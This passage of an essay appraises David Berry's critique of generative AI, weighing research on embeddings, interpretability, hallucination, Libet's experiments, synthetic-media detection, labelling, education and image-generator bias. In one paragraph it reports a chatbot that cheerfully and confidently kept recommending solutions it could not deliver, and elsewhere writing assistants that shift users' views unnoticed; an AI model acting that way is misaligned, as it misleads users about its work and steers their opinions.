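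Embeddings also preserve more of a text than Berry claims. He writes that "You cannot reconstruct the original from the embedding", but in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings.

Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and held that storing them in the weights was copying. The same month the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings, and they concerned different models and different laws. Cooper and colleagues note that two early decisions in the United States held that training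 can be fair use, which leaves open whether a model is itself a copy.

All these tests look for wording, so none of them will detect a chatbot restating Smith's argument in new sentences. In that case, Berry's claim that the source is untraceable still holds up well.

### Reading the weights

Berry calls the weights "asemantic". He says that by their nature they contain nothing to read, and that better research won't change this. A single weight, say 0.013, means nothing by itself, and neither does a single bit in a digital photograph. The important question is whether larger parts of the model mean something.

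A *neuron* in a model is a unit that combines many inputs, each multiplied by a weight, into one number. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a small language model in which many neurons responded to several unrelated things. They trained a second network to break the neurons' activity into *features*, patterns that each respond to one kind of input, such as DNA sequences or legal language. Human raters found most of the features interpretable. Researchers have also found larger shapes. *The world inside neural networks*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes models that arrange the days of the week in a loop, which fits a sequence in which Sunday leads back to Monday.

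Interpretability research has disappointed before. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts how methods that worked on simple models failed on real ones, and how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that no finding has held up over time. Nobody can yet fully interpret a large model, but it no longer seems right to say that there is nothing in it to interpret. Thomas Fel, a researcher interviewed in the Kempner Institute's *A Beautiful Puzzle*, prefers to call a model "a glass box", in which everything is visible but much is not yet understood.

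Fel was leaving that institute, part of Harvard, for Goodfire. His move illustrates Berry's more lasting point, that companies do much of this research, often on their own products, and choose what to look for. Berry also worries that researchers may find the dominant usage of a word inside a model and mistake it for the concept. As the "God" feature shows, a label can easily be tidier than the thing it describes. Open-weight models help because outsiders can test a company's label on texts they choose themselves.

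### Facts and co-occurrence

Berry says that a model cannot separate facts from words that often occur together, because it contains no such distinction. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for this distinction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They gave language models simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and found a direction in the models' internal numbers that separated the two. A direction learned from one topic often worked on others. When they shifted the numbers along this direction, a model treated false statements as true. They also tested negated sentences, where the false version is often the more probable text, to check that they weren't just measuring probability. Other researchers' detectors had failed on sentences containing "not", so such directions are not yet dependable lie detectors.

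Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) identified one cause of invented answers in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features makes the model decline questions by default, and other features, which respond to familiar names, switch that group off. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the facts, it may make up an answer. The researchers also produced this error deliberately by activating the familiarity features for a person the model had no information about.

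For Berry, a model that invents a fact is working normally, since it must always compute some position. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues partly agree. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But a model can also compute the output "I don't know". Kalai's team blame tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so that even a guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75 per cent confident.

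Models contain some information about what is true, and developers can get them to make things up less often. But Berry is right that this information comes from text. If every source a model learned from repeated the same mistake, nothing inside the model would reveal it.

### Whether models can produce something new

Berry's "dat", halfway between a dog and a cat, is an *interpolation*, a point between two known points. He thinks all of a model's outputs are interpolations, and that the new is "not produced but visited". This is mathematically doubtful. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that in more than about a hundred dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the region that the training examples enclose.

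Berry could say that he means, more loosely, that a model's possible outputs exist before anyone asks for them. That is true, but it is also true of a typewriter. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish, so the achievement is finding a good one.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported, in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, that its program AlphaProof had solved three of that year's six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It trained by attempting millions of problems and learning from the proofs that Lean accepted, so it was not drawing only on what people had written. It may well have combined known techniques, but "interpolation" does not explain how it found a combination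 that worked on a new problem. The division of labor is also clear, since people translated the problems into Lean by hand and the program found the proofs.

This supports one part of Berry's argument. In February 2026 he warned that "vector proximity is not verification", and allowed that symbolic systems might supply a ground truth in particular domains. Lean is such a system. It accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules, the either/or logic that Berry contrasts with vectors, and this checking made AlphaProof's proofs certain. There is no equivalent checker for a news report or a history of the Ottoman Empire, however fluently a model writes it.

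## Effects on public knowledge, and the critique Berry calls for

### Post-consciousness

People judge a news report by who wrote it, how well it fits what they already know, and whether others confirm it. Berry's most ambitious claim is that AI alters the minds of the people making these judgments.

In the 2025 article, Berry distinguishes three conditions. Under false consciousness, a person misreads reality, like the courier who thinks he runs a small business. Under algorithmic consciousness, software selects what the person sees, as a news feed does. Under post-consciousness, the person's thinking is partly synthetic, because constant exposure to machine-made culture has supplied some of its content and habits. Somebody could change the courier's mind by showing him the company's accounts, but a person in post-consciousness would read those accounts with a judgement that AI had already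 altered.

Berry illustrates post-consciousness with "trance-like addiction" to TikTok and the spread of "fake news", but neither example shows it. Videos that people filmed can absorb viewers for an entire evening, as television did for earlier generations. Berry also describes users who know that an online relationship is synthetic and feel attached to it anyway. Their predicament is real, but because they know the relationship is synthetic, they have kept the distinction that post-consciousness is supposed to blur.

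Better evidence would show people losing track of which thoughts are their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Tim Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people develop ideas, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later which were which. People were less accurate after using AI, especially when the chatbot had supplied only the idea or only the wording. This supports a modest version of Berry's claim, but people make similar mistakes without AI, such as forgetting which friend told them a joke. To show that AI had changed consciousness in kind, researchers would need to find an effect that friends, books and television don't have, and Berry has not said what that would be.

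### Intermediation and the half-second

Berry uses the term *intermediation* to explain how software gets into people's thinking. It is his translation of Adorno's *Vermittlung*, usually translated as "mediation", which for Adorno covers the relating and comparing that a person does to understand something. In *Intermediation*, Berry prefers a word that suggests a broker. A platform stands between a person and the world, does some of the comparing itself, and profits from it, much as a bank earns interest by standing between savers and borrowers.

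The critical theorist Darrow Schecter, who commented on the essay, suggested that this was more a reconceptualisation of *Vermittlung* than a new translation. Berry thanks him in a note, but was still calling it a translation in February 2026. Schecter's description is better, because Berry added the profit-making broker to the concept.

Intermediation is *extractive* when the platform hides its position, so that a TikTok video seems spontaneously interesting and Google's autocomplete feels like the user's own thought. Chatbot personas help to hide the platform's role. Berry cites a *New York Times* reporter whose daughter asked ChatGPT about its favourite food and was told pizza, partly because it is "perfect for sharing with friends". Such an answer makes the chatbot seem like a companion with tastes, and draws attention away from the company that designed it. Intermediation is *critical*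 when users know the system's position, choose the system by their own criteria and declare that they have used it.

Berry places the extractive form in the half-second before a conscious decision, and relies on the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet for the timing. In the early 1980s Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot circling a clock face when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity on the scalp, called the *readiness potential*, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The difference, 350 milliseconds, is the lower of Berry's figures. His upper figure, 500 milliseconds, matches Libet's separate finding on how long people take to become aware of a touch.

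In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. They modelled brain activity *x* as a quantity that drifts at random until it crosses a threshold and sets off a movement:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + noise

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Libet had averaged many recordings, lined up at the moment of movement. Because every recording ended in a crossing, the average climbs gradually, even if the brain had decided nothing when the climb began. On this account, the brain commits to moving at about the time people report feeling the urge, and most of the gap disappears.

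Findings about wrist movements may also not apply to opinions. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities by pressing a button. A readiness potential appeared when both charities would receive the same amount regardless of the choice, but was largely absent when the choice decided which one received $1,000. Neuroscientists still disagree about what the signal is, but Libet's experiment does not show that a half-second gap precedes judgements in general.

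Berry's argument would be stronger without the half-second gap. TikTok selects a video before the viewer sees it, and the viewer then has several seconds to swipe it away. Berry writes that people should worry less about "the precise milliseconds of a model's latency" than about how companies design their systems, although he returns to the half-second later in the same sentence.

Experiments on writing tools support the point about design. Schneier on Security's *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024) describes one in which positive autocomplete suggestions led people to write more positive restaurant reviews, and negative suggestions did the reverse. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, found that such tools can also change what people think. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants who wrote with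 a biased assistant moved towards its position, and most did not notice the bias. Warning them, before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect. This is good evidence for extractive intermediation, but it is a problem for the critical form, which relies on making the intermediary visible. Users may also need to be able to turn the suggestions off or change them.

### Verification, access and memory

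Berry predicts three kinds of public harm. Credentials and official-looking sources will stop being reliable signs of truth, which he calls a verification crisis. Wealthy people will pay for tools that identify synthetic material while others go without. And societies will increasingly remember their past through AI answers.

People are already poor at recognising synthetic pictures. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that more than 12,500 players of an online quiz classified images correctly 62 per cent of the time. If that accuracy held for both kinds of image, and 100 pictures in every 1,000 were synthetic, people would correctly identify 62 of them and mistake 342 real ones for synthetic. Most of the pictures they suspected would therefore be real, which fits what Berry calls "synthetic uncertainty".

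In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97 per cent of 9,000 people failed a test with two AI songs and one human one. That figure is less alarming if passing meant getting all three right, because someone guessing at random would then fail 87.5 per cent of the time.

Practice makes a large difference in detecting AI-generated text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated, and the majority verdict was wrong about only one. This counts against Berry's prediction about wealth, since experience helped these readers, not an expensive detector. Money may matter more for the quality of what people read, because careful reporting is often behind a paywall and companies usually reserve their best models for subscribers.

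Established institutions also still have some authority. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 38 per cent of people said they would check a doubtful claim with a news source they trusted, while 9 per cent said they would ask a chatbot. So far, people have serious trouble judging isolated images, but there has been no general collapse of trusted sources.

The evidence on AI answers is closer to what Berry feared. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. The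 journalists tested free versions from mid-2025, and models have improved since.

A better model would not necessarily solve the sourcing problem. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026) describes AI interfaces as gatekeepers that often obscure where information came from and weaken the link between readers and publishers. Chatbots' errors are also harder to correct. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, argues that remedies such as fact-checking often assume somebody intended to communicate the falsehood, whereas nobody intended to communicate what a chatbot invents. None of this measures what a society remembers over decades. Berry's evidence on that question is mainly that his undergraduates ask chatbots for facts and definitions, and he accepts that it needs more empirical work.

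### Labels and signed photographs

Governments are beginning to require labels on AI-generated content. China has required both visible labels and hidden markers since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to add machine-readable marks to synthetic output and requires disclosure of deepfakes. It exempts AI-written text on public matters from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to add the machine-readable marks.

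Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or an AI program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made a file, and later tampering invalidates the signature. But anyone can remove the record, and a file without one might be genuine or fake. In October 2025 *Washington Post* reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

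Labels do affect people who see them. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people believed headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by a person. People still counted AI origin against a text, which suggests, as Deezer's labels do, that the Inversion has not happened.

Berry may yet prove partly right about the reversed default, because of a measure meant to protect genuine photographs. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches a signed C2PA record to every picture its camera app takes. If viewers come to expect these records, they will suspect unsigned photographs, and photographers will have to prove that their work is real.

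### Slot machines and printing presses

In *Generation Vector*, Berry (2026) warns that people born after about 2007 are learning "slot machine cognition", in which they keep prompting a system they don't understand and hope for a good result. He argues that democracy needs "printing press cognition", the habit of tracing claims to sources and demanding explanations.

The gambling part of the comparison is older. Digital Humanities Now's *Prompt Anxiety* (2025), an extract from one of Berry's essays, likens prompting to the gambling that Benjamin wrote about. That August, Cory Doctorow's blog Pluralistic (2025), drawing on a programmer known as Glyph, explicitly compared prompting to playing a slot machine. A programmer who keeps giving the model another ten minutes may spend six hours on a job that would have taken four by hand, and remember only the final success.

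The other half makes the printing press look better than it was. Early printers also published a great deal of nonsense, including a popular manual for hunting witches. Readers learned to trace claims with the help of libraries, footnotes and editors, which took centuries to develop. A chatbot that linked each claim to a reliable source could encourage the same habit, although the broadcasters' findings suggest that many chatbots did not do so in 2025.

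Berry quotes seven teenagers, aged 16 to 19, without explaining how he chose them. They notice more than his theory predicts. Sarah, 17, says her friends joke that heavy users "start to sound like AI", and James, 19, complains about worksheets on which a teacher's AI had already filled in the answers.

Berry distinguishes "dead friction", such as formatting citations, from "living friction", such as struggling to put a half-formed thought into words, and worries that AI removes both. He allows that this worry may be mistaken, as was Socrates' fear that writing would destroy memory. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Berry's distinction with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. When they later worked without it, they scored 17 per cent worse than students who had never had one. A version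 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

### Constellational analysis of an image generator

Berry models constellational analysis on Benjamin's reading of the shopping arcades of nineteenth-century Paris as places where architecture, trade and ways of seeing met. For an image generator, Berry proposes studying the data, model, interface, labour and aesthetics, but he does not work through a case.

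Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is a good example because its developers documented it well. In 2023 *Bloomberg* reporters used it to generate hundreds of pictures of judges. About 3 per cent showed women, although women were 34 per cent of judges in the United States.

The training *data* consisted of images and captions from the web, which reflect who held the job in the past and whom editors chose to picture. The *model* can exaggerate that pattern. At each step, the program estimates the noise in the picture twice, without the prompt (*ε*₀) and with it (*ε*₁), and then overshoots the difference:

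*ε* = *ε*₀ + *s*(*ε*₁ − *ε*₀)

A typical value of *s* is 7.5. Raising it makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less, so a moderate association between "judge" and men can become a very strong one.

A user types a few words into the *interface* and gets a finished picture, so a user who doesn't specify a person's sex gets the default. Companies can also add words to a prompt without showing the user. In February 2024, Gemini, which Google had tuned to show a range of people, produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google then suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

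The *labour* includes that of photographers whose work went into the data, illustrators who may lose commissions to generated images, and people who scored pictures for attractiveness. Developers trained a program on such scores and used it to choose images for the later stages of Stable Diffusion's training, so the raters' taste influenced its *aesthetics*. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, describes the general style in *Eating the Future*, calling AI slop a "mash made from stock photos, commercials, Reddit, and Pinterest".

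Studying the parts together helps explain why fixing one can fail. Changing Gemini's instructions, for example, did not enable it to recognize when diversity was historically plausible. But Berry does not say how to decide which part matters most, or what evidence would show an analysis to be wrong. In the case of the judges, *Bloomberg*'s count established that there was something to explain.

### Testing the method

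In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) identify three weaknesses in their field. They do not name Berry, and they finished the paper six days after his article appeared, but their criticisms are a useful test of his argument.

They object to critics who condemn a probabilistic system because of one bad output. Berry seldom does this, and he notes beneath one of his own generated pictures that the same prompt would probably produce a different image next time. However, he does base large claims about society on single examples, as with TikTok.

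Offert and Dhaliwal also criticise theories that treat AI as a black box and guess at its workings from the chat window. Berry's essays do better because they discuss embeddings and number formats in detail, though he gets some of that detail wrong. Offert and Dhaliwal also object to picturing a system as a fixed stack, in which a given input always leads to the same output. They recommend thinking about pipelines, whose data, models and instructions keep changing. Constellational analysis could accommodate this, but Berry's list of parts has no dates, and a study of Gemini's pictures from February 2024 was out of date within weeks.

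Berry's attention to ownership fills a gap in the field. Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024), in *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, converted 300 articles into vectors and grouped similar ones. Words about class appeared mostly in one subfield, while words about race and gender were more widespread. Their study is a good example of what Berry calls constellational digital humanities, because they used embeddings to examine criticism of AI.

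Berry (2024) shared a draft of *Generative AI and the condition of knowledge* with the Humanist mailing list eight days before *AI and Society* received the submission. A web search finds no published replies to the article, only copies of it, machine-written summaries and Berry's own posts. Scholars may have discussed it in journals that such a search misses.

### The critic's own judgement

Berry himself raises the hardest objection to his theory, that AI may already have shaped the critic's judgement. He responds with "recursive critique", which would examine how AI changes the conditions of criticism as well as its objects.

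In *AI Sprints*, Berry (2025) recounts building software with a chatbot that kept recommending solutions to a problem it could not solve. Its cheerful, confident tone encouraged him to persist, which he calls the "competence effect". He realized the chatbot was failing only because the code didn't work.

Nothing alerts a researcher when a model interprets material poorly. Berry imagines a researcher asking a model to sort interviews about insecure work into themes. The model suggests "financial stress" and "work-life balance", which sound reasonable but leave out power and ownership. Berry calls accepting such themes uncritically "cognitive delegation".

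Critics can reduce this risk without being certain about their own minds. Two researchers could sort the interviews separately before either sees the model's themes, and then argue about the differences. Berry similarly recommends combining work with AI and ordinary collaboration, since colleagues with different commitments challenge one another. Such checks work only if AI's influence is partial. If post-consciousness were complete, nobody could confirm it, and Berry's own theory would be suspect.

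### What Berry proposes

Berry's general aim is "explainable forms of life". He takes the term "forms of life" from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who uses it to mean bundles of social practices that have developed to solve problems. By 2026 he was writing of an "explanatory form of life", in which people routinely ask how a system produced an output and whose interests it serves. For example, if an automated check rejected a tenant, the tenant would know whom to ask why, and somebody would have to answer.

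Berry proposes redirecting AI systems rather than abandoning them. He borrows the idea of *détournement* from the Situationists, radicals who turned pieces of commercial culture against their original purpose. He says resistance should work "through, rather than against" computational systems, though his examples include disrupting data centres, which is hard to describe as working through them.

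Berry prefers federated networks such as Mastodon, where independently run servers exchange posts and no single company ranks them all. This would limit companies' ability to extract value by acting as intermediaries, but Mastodon has fewer than a million monthly users, and federated servers can carry fakes as easily as any others.

Berry also proposes that communities verify material together. Community Notes on X partly tests this idea, although a company runs it. Volunteers write corrections, and X displays one only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that a displayed note cut later reposts by nearly half. Requiring agreement across political lines makes the notes more credible, but it also keeps most of them from appearing. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 per cent never reached the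 public.

Finally, Berry wants universities to protect slow thought, and quotes his own university's motto, "to be still and know". Many are moving the other way. In 2025, California State University arranged ChatGPT access for more than 460,000 students. Following Berry's advice would require universities to fund small seminars and oral examinations, where students must explain an argument without a chatbot.
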